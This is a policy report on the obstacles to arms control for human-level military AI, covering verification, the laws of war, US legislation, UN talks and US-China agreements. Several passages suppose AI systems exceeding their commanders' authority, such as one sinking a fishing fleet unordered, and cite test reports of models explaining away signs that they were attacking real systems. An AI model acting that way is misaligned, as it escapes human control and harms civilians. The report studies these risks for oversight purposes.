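RAND's main study of the question reaches a similar overall judgement. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out a framework of conditions that make such attacks more or less likely. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely. However, an attack is relatively more likely when a country wants to keep an existing monopoly on human-level AI than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one.

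The condition for attack suggests a reason. A country that already had human-level AI would know what the technology could do, so it might raise its estimate of the chance that a rival's version would become a serious threat from 30 to 60 percent. If its AI also made it better at hacking, it might expect sabotage to succeed 70 percent of the time instead of 50. With the loss still at 100, the threshold would rise from 15 to 42. Promises meant to calm a rival during the race would therefore have to cover the years after someone won.

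## Why is human-level AI harder to limit by treaty than other weapons?

Human-level AI would be harder to limit by treaty than most weapons because a shipping company and a navy could use the same system. Inspectors could not find out how the navy used it without learning secrets unrelated to the treaty. Narrow autonomous weapons already pose part of this problem, but general systems make it worse because a new instruction can change what they do and anyone with the files can copy them.

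### What has made arms control work

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity to the present. It concludes that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make one work. States want to limit a weapon that seems more horrible than useful. They can make the limit work if it is clear what is forbidden, armed forces can obey it in war, each side can check that the other is complying, and only a few countries have to agree.

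Whether states will give up a weapon usually depends most on how useful it is. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, yet most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers keep their bombs, because nothing else gives them the same advantage. In 1139 Pope Innocent II banned the use of crossbows against Christians, but armies were using them widely before the end of the century.

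When states do want a limit, a simple rule such as "no gas" helps because it is easy to understand and obey. Rules that let submarines and bombers attack only some targets broke down in the world wars. Fear of retaliation also helps. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to bomb German ones in return.

States can sometimes check on one another without inspectors. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships but did not provide for inspections, perhaps because governments assumed they would notice a rival building a battleship.

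The table applies these tests to a small drone that finds and attacks people by itself, and to human-level AI.

| Test | Small autonomous attack drone | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| How useful is it? | Very useful to infantry, but artillery and remotely piloted drones can do much of the same work | Useful in nearly every part of war and of the economy |
| How horrible does it seem? | Easy to picture as a machine that hunts people | Depends on the use; a planning model injures nobody directly |
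| Is there a clear line? | States could ban all armed drones below a certain weight | No obvious line separates a military planner from a civilian one |
| Can states check? | Inspectors can see the size and the warhead, but not how the drone picks targets | The files may be identical whether the user is an army or a bank |
| How many countries must agree? | Many, because drones are cheap | Few at first, but more as copies spread |

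Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about drone swarms could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software, because outsiders can see a drone's size but not its programming. Such a ban would be a serious loss for an army that depends on remotely piloted drones. Human-level AI has no characteristic size or shape, so states could not limit it in the same way.

Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise of "no AI" to nineteenth-century states promising not to industrialise. They think states could still ban particular military uses of AI, because nineteenth-century states restricted some products of industry, such as exploding bullets. Such bans work best when each use needs its own product. One human-level model could have thousands of uses, so a ban would have to restrict what its owners ask it to do.

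### Telling uses apart and keeping secrets

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why states can check limits on some technologies but not on others. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot be the reason. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties matter.

The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on whether the two look different, are made differently and appear in different places, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship, for example, is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has guns and armour. When the uses look alike, states need closer inspections to catch cheating.

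The other property is integration, Vaynman and Volpe's term for how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky because the inspector also learns about uses that the treaty doesn't cover. For instance, an inspector looking for armed drones in a factory could learn how the country builds its unarmed ones.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
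| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970, and the first satellites. Best prospects for a treaty | Aircraft. Treaties are possible if they restrict inspections or do without them |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material. Treaties are possible with close inspections | Satellites since about 1970, and AI. A "dead zone" for treaties |

Aircraft have many uses, but a fighter looks different from an airliner. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe therefore allowed inspections of combat aircraft but limited when and where they could take place.

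Satellites became harder to limit by treaty as they improved. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without setting up inspections of satellites. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The two superpowers held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, but the talks failed. The Soviets wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about other American systems.

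Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed over time. They found that 23 cases strongly support it and none contradicts it. But they were judging their own theory, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of those is motor vehicles, which states may never have had much reason to limit.

Long-range rockets provide better evidence, because the prospects for a treaty changed as the technology changed. In 1964, two years after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. The Americans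 dropped their demand for inspections, and the first limits on missiles followed. Better spy satellites helped too, but in a 1971 estimate, American intelligence told the two kinds of rocket apart by their designs and launch facilities.

This history also shows that a technology can leave the dead zone if governments build its military version differently. Vaynman and Volpe hope that a "cartel" of leading states and companies could do this for AI by agreeing to make military systems recognisable.

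### Why a reactor is easier to inspect than a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and some people have proposed a similar agency for AI. Like AI, nuclear technology has civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so satellite pictures cannot show which it is doing.

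States accept nuclear inspectors because inspecting a plant reveals little about the rest of their military power. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal nuclear trade secrets, but raised no concern about other military secrets. They also thought that proof that West Germany was not building a bomb would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

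Inspecting a frontier model could reveal far more than inspecting other weapons. To learn whether a country was using a model for war, inspectors might need to see the model's algorithms, training data and uses. If a navy let them question the model that plans its defence of a strait, they could ask how it would respond to a long missile attack and learn that the fleet would run out of interceptors on the fourth day. If the same model also guarded military networks and ran a bank's software, a weakness the inspectors found in it could put the strait's defence, the networks and the bank at risk.

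Inspectors with full access to a model's files might also be able to take a copy of the model, which they could not do with a reactor. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe therefore call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

Their argument is strongest against inspections that require access to the model itself. It would be weaker if engineers found a way to confirm one fact about a model without revealing anything else about it. States might also decide that a limit was worth some loss of secrecy, as they have with other intrusive inspections.

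### Counting launchers under New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, covered weapons that are easier to limit than human-level AI. According to NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in total. It also provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and an exchange of data twice a year (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). A launcher is large, takes a long time to build and has few other uses, so each side could compare the other's declarations with what its own satellites and inspectors saw.

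The treaty still did not last. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the numerical limits for one more year without verification. President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. But the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The Trump administration wants any new agreement to include China. In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

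New START ended for political reasons, even though the United States and Russia still knew how to count launchers. A limit can therefore fail even when both sides can verify it. A treaty on human-level AI would also depend on political will, and compliance would be much harder to verify.

### When a weapon can change overnight

A country can change software in an afternoon, far faster than it could turn a civilian building into a missile silo. Scharre and Lamberth warn that a state could pass an inspection of its AI weapons and update them as soon as the inspectors left.

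Suppose a country has hidden an illegal silo, and each of 18 inspections a year has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 85 percent. Suppose instead that the violation is targeting software that an army installs on its drones for one day of testing a year. If each inspection lasts a day and the dates are random, the chance that one falls on the day of the test is only about 5 percent. If that inspection also has a 10 percent chance of finding the software, the overall chance of detection is about 0.5 percent. The army also knows when inspectors are present and can test on another day, so its real risk of being caught could be close to zero.

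Narrow autonomous weapons already have this weakness, but someone must still write and install the forbidden software. A human-level model might need no new software. It could write a logistics program one day and direct two hundred drones the next because an officer asked it to. Inspectors who examined the model before that request would find nothing illegal, even if they understood it perfectly.

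Military drones directed by a human-level AI model would need a data link and a way to accept the model's orders. Inspectors could look for this equipment, but a delivery company that used one system to direct its drones would have something similar. A model used only to advise officers would be even harder to detect, because it would only have to show them its plan on a screen.

### Copies, theft and small groups

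AI models are also hard to limit by treaty because they can be copied. Copying the 500-gigabyte model described earlier would take a little over an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second link. If someone steals uranium, an accurate inventory will show that some is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors confirmed that the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed those missiles, but no inspector could confirm that a country had deleted its last copy of a model.

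Theft of a model is a realistic concern, given the weak security Brundage described at leading AI companies. A thief would still need computers to run the model, but one large server might be enough for a single copy. A treaty among the few countries able to train such a model could therefore become much less effective after one theft, or after one company published its model for anyone to download.

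James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that access to AI by individuals and small groups is a greater danger than new weapons in the hands of states. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he is sure that more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Fear of retaliation has often restrained governments, and they would also risk infecting their own people. A small group with no territory to defend may have neither of these reasons to hold back.

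Fearon sees some hope for an agreement, because the United States and China would both be in danger. The United States and the Soviet Union were also rivals, but they came to share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A similar agreement on AI would require each government to police its own companies and laboratories. That would be difficult, because wide access to the same AI could bring enormous scientific benefits and forbidden work would be hard to spot.

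A group that had instructions for a weapon would still have to make and deliver it. Fearon notes that producing a chemical or biological agent on a large scale is difficult and easier for the authorities to notice. An infectious agent that spread by itself would remove much of that obstacle, but experts disagree about whether AI could help design one.

### Physical traces, visible harm and fear

The best reply to this pessimism is that AI depends on hardware. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Scharre and Lamberth point out that in 2020 the United States was able to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan because the factories there used American equipment. Governments might limit AI training by controlling the chip supply in a similar way, or watch for the large data centres where training takes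 place.

Limiting computing power would be easier than inspecting models, but better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Vaynman and Volpe note that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American chip restrictions. An observer also cannot tell from a large data centre whether the AI being trained or run there is for a hospital or a navy. A limit on computing would therefore restrict both civilian and military work, and it would do little about models that already exist.

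Even if states could verify compliance with a limit, they might not feel enough urgency to agree on one. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, argues that human-level AI is an information technology whose harms are hard to see, which makes leaders less willing to give up an advantage. States have agreed to binding treaties on weapons that cause direct physical harm, such as nuclear and chemical weapons, but UN expert groups have produced only non-binding recommendations on cyberattacks, and no agreement restricts military automation.

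Visible harm does not guarantee a treaty, however. Dumbacher lists autonomous weapons among the technologies that cause physical harm, but the only international control she names for them is a political declaration. Her argument also applies better to some uses of human-level AI than to others. If a planning model misled an admiral, the public might see only the admiral's mistake, whereas everyone would see the harm if a flotilla directed by AI sank a ferry, and governments might then come under pressure to act.

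Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, think fear could supply the missing urgency. Fear of nuclear catastrophe helped build public support for arms control, and pressure from scientists and governments helped produce the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But fear has not removed the need for verification. The missile talks of 1964 failed even though the Cuban crisis was recent. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme after signing it.

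## Would existing rules on autonomous weapons cover it?

Existing rules on autonomous weapons would mostly cover a human-level system that chose and attacked targets by itself, but would mostly not cover one that planned a campaign while officers approved each strike. The laws of war apply in both cases, but they place their duties on people, and it may be hard to find anyone to punish for an unlawful attack that nobody ordered.

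### The laws of war

The laws of war bind armed forces whatever weapons they use. The rule of distinction requires them to tell military targets from civilians and to attack only the military ones. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That wording comes from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts both rules.

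Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, doubted that a machine could follow either rule. Fighters sometimes arm ordinary pickup trucks and cover them with tarpaulins, and snipers fire from buildings where civilians live. This doubt applies more strongly to weapons that use narrow AI than to human-level AI, which could notice something odd about a truck and send a drone to look from another side. But many of frontier models' mistakes still come from misinterpreting what they see.

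The protocol also covers the planning of attacks. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If an AI writes the plan, this duty falls on the officers who adopt the plan, not on the AI, although what is feasible for them depends on how much time and information they have.

Members of the protocol must also check, before adopting a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", whether using it would break international law. The Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. These reviews suit the Phalanx much better than a general system, whose behaviour nobody can list in advance. Lawyers may also disagree about whether planning software is a weapon, means or method.

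### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Members can add protocols, as they did in 1995 to ban blinding lasers, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposed protocol.

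By 2025 the treaty's expert group had drafted a working definition of autonomous weapons as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening in those tasks. The draft has no legal force. Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that the text before the treaty's members in November 2026 could form the basis of a future instrument.

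Support for a treaty has grown. Klare counted about two dozen states in favour of a ban in 2019. Halfway through the November 2026 review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a binding agreement could regulate these weapons without banning them all.

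The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. Governments agreed only to hold more talks and, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

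The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions on autonomous weapons without consensus, but they aren't binding. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on these weapons in New York. The United States voted for that resolution but opposed the next one in 2025. A separate resolution in December 2024 covered military AI more broadly and affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of such systems, which would include a planning model that doesn't control a weapon.

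### The American-led declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers weapons and "decision support systems", including planning software. It calls for legal reviews, testing, and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

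The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy says states should make sure that military AI has "explicit, well-defined uses", a provision that fits human-level AI badly. If a navy bought a system because it could take on unfamiliar work, it would have to either list so many uses that the list restricted nothing or list only a few and give up much of the system's value. The declaration is voluntary, so there is no penalty for a state that ignores the provision.

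### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, is Defense Department policy, not law. It defines these weapons by their ability to "select and engage targets" on their own.

Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before operational use. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". Under the defence law for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days.

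The directive separates these weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need the senior officials' approval, even if its software finds possible targets, ranks them and points them out to the operator. The directive also excludes cyber weapons. These exclusions made sense when software mostly helped an operator aim, but they matter more if it has also written the plan.

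In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and to review it every year. The order calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This requirement covers more than target selection, because an AI system could choose every target lawfully and still exceed the authority its commander gave it.

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need only an update, although people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. An update could be enough to cover a patrol boat with human-level AI on board, since the boat clearly selects and engages targets. An update would have to change the definitions' scope to cover a system that only plans.

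### What Congress has done for fiscal 2027

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text meant to turn much of the Pentagon's policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the text as largely supportive of autonomous weapons. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but also to design systems so that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

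The committee's text would require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. It would also require the system to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work against an enemy who adapts, but it might struggle to do so because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

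The text would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not forbid using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, although a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the text alone, a president could therefore make the final decision from a list of options that an AI had prepared.

The committee took substantial parts of its text from U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill covers autonomous weapons and any other "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon operates. It defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the circumstances in which a system is working, supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law.

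This is close to a full definition of human control, but the bill weakens it in several places. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a weapon, but only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could design a boat to work without supervision when its communications are jammed, then argue that supervision was not appropriate. The bill also defines force as kinetic, which leaves out cyberattacks. Its strongest safeguard is certification by the testing office, with new tests after any significant software update, but this applies only to weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision.

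One of its reporting rules would be unusually useful for planning systems. The Pentagon would have to record cases in which an AI selected targets that conflicted with the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked them. For example, an officer who rejected an AI's plan to sink a fishing fleet would have to report it, and the next commander to use the same model could learn from the report.

The House version gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force by an AI-enabled system. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate committee went into much more detail but did not directly address the existing waivers, so it is unclear whether they would survive.

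The House passed its bill on July 22. The Senate had failed to take up its own a week earlier, when a motion to begin debate received 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Negotiators therefore worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's text, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released their compromise on December 8. At that point it still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

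The compromise includes measures to promote autonomous weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and standards for networked autonomous defences against small drones. The committee's June wording shows which safeguards senators of both parties would accept, but only the final law can bind the Pentagon.

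### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short statement included no means of verification. It covered only the decision itself, so either country could still use AI to interpret warnings or recommend a launch.

The two governments turned to AI more generally in 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The channel would not limit what either side could build, but it could help one government tell the other that it had not ordered an attack if a patrol boat's software misfired.

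Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

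Bessent's version is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers all military decisions. It is also very weak, since an officer who only glances at a plan counts as involved in the decision. The Chinese phrase sounds stricter but doesn't mention military decisions. Without a shared text, each government could keep its own version of the promise and accuse the other of breaking it.

### Which uses the rules cover

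The table applies each rule to on-board, directing and advising use. It leaves out the US-China dialogue and incident channel because they don't restrict any use.

| Rule and legal force | On-board use | Directing use | Advising use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war: binding | Covered; duties fall on the people who send the weapon | Covered; duties fall on the commander | Covered; officers who adopt the plan must verify targets |
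| Weapons review: binding on members of the 1977 protocol, Pentagon policy in the US | Covered | Covered if lawyers review the AI together with its weapons | Disputed |
| UN working definition of 2025: draft only | Covered | Covered unless a person approves each target | Not covered |
| General Assembly resolutions: not binding | Covered | Covered | Only the resolution on military AI applies |
| American-led declaration: voluntary | Covered | Covered | Covered |
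| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version: Pentagon policy, with waivers | Senior review | Senior review unless an operator selects the targets | No senior review |
| Senate committee's text of June 2026: proposed law | Covered | Covered | Partly covered, where the advice leads to a use of force |
| US-China statement of 2024: political promise | Nuclear use only | Nuclear use only | Advice allowed if people decide |
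| Shenzhen understanding: unwritten | Covered, by Bessent's account | Covered, by Bessent's account | Covered, by Bessent's account |

The broadest rules are mostly voluntary or unwritten. The laws of war are the exception, but they do not require an armed force to test a planning system or let outsiders inspect it. The more detailed rules apply mainly to weapons that fire by themselves.

### A lawful list of targets and a bad plan

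Suppose the navy's AI proposes 60 strikes over three days to keep the strait open. Three officers separately approve strikes on a substation that powers a coastal radar, a fuel depot, and a bridge that missile launchers use. Each officer checks the target carefully and reasonably judges the strike lawful. Together, the three strikes leave a city's hospital without mains power, fuel for its generator or a road for supplies.

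Under the Pentagon's definition, no autonomous weapon took part, because an operator selected every target. The UN working definition leads to the same result. Yet the AI chose the combination of targets, and no person approved that combination. People can also overlook the combination when they divide up the work, but an AI that produces plans quickly gives them less time to notice.

A small change to the definition's wording would help only a little. One bill before the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as a system that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further intervention. The "or" could bring in software that only identifies targets, which "select and engage" leaves out. But the software would still have to count as part of a weapon system. Much of a campaign plan, such as when to set a deadline or whether to attack the mainland at all, also doesn't concern particular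 targets.

Existing rules may be more adaptable than this suggests. Basumallik and colleagues report that Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service interprets the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as requiring people to be involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon. On that reading, a commander who approved 60 targets without understanding the plan would not have met the standard. Also, commanders have always relied on plans that other people wrote.

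If 30 officers prepare a plan, however, the laws of war bind all 30, and any of them can object that the hospital will lose power. If an AI does their work, the whole duty may fall on the one officer who approves the plan. That officer needs enough time to examine the whole plan, and none of these rules sets a minimum time for doing so.

Cyberattacks are another gap. If the AI shut down the same substation by hacking it, neither Directive 3000.09 nor the definition of force in Kelly's bill would apply. The laws of war would still protect the hospital if the attackers could expect the power cut to kill patients.

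### When nobody ordered the unlawful act

Now suppose the AI directly commands the drones and has been ordered only to keep the strait open. It sinks a fleet of fishing boats to stop them from laying mines. Klare asked who would be accountable when a machine decides to kill unlawfully. The answer depends on whether accountability means compensation or punishment.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because it answers for what its armed forces do and can't excuse itself by blaming its equipment. The victims' families could have a strong claim against it even if no officer had committed a crime.

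Punishing a person is much harder. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness, and the commander may have expected the AI to leave the boats alone. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes they knew or should have known their subordinates would commit. But a machine can't commit a crime, so a court might find there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Prosecutors would have similar trouble with the engineers, who may not have known about the strait.

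This problem is older than human-level AI. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, and no court convicted anyone. But investigators could examine what the ship's captain knew when he gave the order to fire and why he thought the plane was attacking, while with the fishing fleet there might be no such decision to examine.

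The House provision would help by requiring the Pentagon to identify the responsible commander in advance, which would give that officer a strong reason to ask what the system might do. But if the officer could not have predicted or stopped the attack, punishment would be unfair and would do little to prevent the next one.

Evidence from tests could make responsibility clearer over time. In 2026 Anthropic published detailed accounts of models that explained away signs that they were attacking real systems. A commander who gave a similar model control of two hundred drones, without limits on what it could attack, would find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the result. So would the officials who approved the system, if they had been shown the evidence.

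## What new limits have been proposed, and could anyone check them?

The newest proposals range from a hotline for AI accidents to computer chips that would report whether their owners had complied with a treaty. The modest proposals limit very little, so there is little to check. The most demanding ones could reveal that a country had trained a larger model than it promised, but not that an officer had used a permitted model to plan a war.

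### Talking before a crisis

Suppose an American system that defends military networks detects an intrusion and automatically disables the computer it came from. That computer belongs to a Chinese headquarters, whose own system treats this as an attack and disables an American computer in return. Within minutes, each government may have to decide whether the other has started a war, although nobody on either side ordered anything.

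In September 2026 an American expert, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese expert, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Jiang wants a military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The channel that the United States announced later that month has a similar purpose.

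In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) argues that a hotline is a confidence-building measure, not arms control. It has no means of verification or enforcement, and it would not change the balance of AI power. It would still be worth having if it prevented even one mistaken retaliation.

A government could abuse the hotline by calling a deliberate attack an accident, or it could not answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne quotes, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. She expects nobody in the Chinese system to want to talk until top leaders decide on a response, which may take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over by then.

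*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular contact before anything goes wrong. Such talks could settle in advance what a duty officer may say without asking permission. But even a truthful message might be hard to believe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that governments usually resolve misunderstandings by exchanging evidence until they agree on what happened. A government that can't explain why its AI attacked, or promise that it won't attack again, has little evidence to offer.

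Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries don't use the same words for different amounts of machine autonomy. The experts in the dialogue drew up separate American and Chinese lists of terms, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. By October 2025 they had not agreed on a common list, and the American side's terms did not include "meaningful human control", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025).

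Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes starting with limits on AI in nuclear forces. It doubts that treaties designed for two superpowers can be adapted for three nuclear peers, but it sees widespread worry about AI as a source of momentum for new limits. Governments might therefore agree on AI in nuclear forces more easily than on other questions about either technology.

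The usual objection to new limits is that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. Perry World House replies that what matters is the pace at which armed forces can absorb AI, which is much slower. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command than for intelligence and planning, where the Pentagon has already switched models within months.

### Banning AI from nuclear decisions

A ban on particular uses would go further. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Sisson would allow only people to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. As AsiaOne describes these rules, a person could still order such an attack.

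The nuclear ban would build on Biden and Xi's 2024 statement. A proposal published in Breaking Defense (2025) would extend that statement to other nuclear powers and work out how to verify it. Britain and France have already made similar statements. China was harder to persuade, and The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) suggests this was because the United States, Britain and France had already promised human control in 2022, so China had little to gain by bargaining over it.

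If China invited American observers to a launch drill, they would see officers receive an order, check its code and turn their keys, but they could not tell whether an AI model had interpreted the radar data or recommended the order. They might have no clear evidence of cheating until a nuclear attack. To rule out a model's involvement, they would have to inspect China's warning and command systems, which are among its most closely guarded secrets, and return after every software update.

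States might keep to the ban anyway, because few leaders want to give control of their most destructive weapons to a system that might misread a crisis or be hacked. Most would keep people in charge even if a rival cheated. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals might also insist on human control of each other's forces, since a fully autonomous force could be more dangerous than one run by human officers.

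The most likely exception is a government that builds a "dead hand" to retaliate automatically. It would have some reason to reveal the system, because a system can't deter adversaries who don't know it exists.

Domestic law could make the promise more credible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants American law to set enforceable limits on military AI, so that neither the Pentagon nor the companies can set them alone. Foreign governments could read the law and follow the hearings, but they still couldn't see how officers used a classified system.

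Like the 2024 statement, the ban covers only the last step, which is its main weakness. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that AI advice can cause unintended escalation even when a person is formally in control. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that by the time an AI system requests approval for a strike, it is too late for the person approving it to exercise control.

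### Making military AI recognisable

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to recognise, rather than limit AI itself. Military models might carry a cryptographic marker, run on special chips, or stay on networks with no outside connection. They might also have to show their reasoning in a form people can follow. Auditors would check that these features were present and working.

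Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the same standards to receive advanced military AI. Vaynman and Volpe compare this to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members require safeguards from countries that buy nuclear technology. If the cartel worked, states could later limit particular military systems without inspecting every civilian one.

Vaynman and Volpe give three reasons why companies have joined such arrangements before. Some wanted higher prices, which wood products with the Forest Stewardship Council's label can command. Others feared exclusion, as in the American chemical industry, which stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the Chemical Weapons Convention shut it out of regulated markets. The third reason is that governments can do work that companies can't, as customs officers do under the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep conflict diamonds out of the trade.

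The Pentagon's recent contracts support the argument about exclusion, although the Pentagon used its influence to remove limits. When Anthropic kept two restrictions on Claude, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and moved most of its classified work to other companies. A government with that much influence could probably make its suppliers add markers.

The evidence on price is mixed. Anthropic made a separate version of Claude for national security work, but the Pentagon's main AI portal offers models that the public also uses. A department in a hurry has little reason to pay extra for a special version that arrives later.

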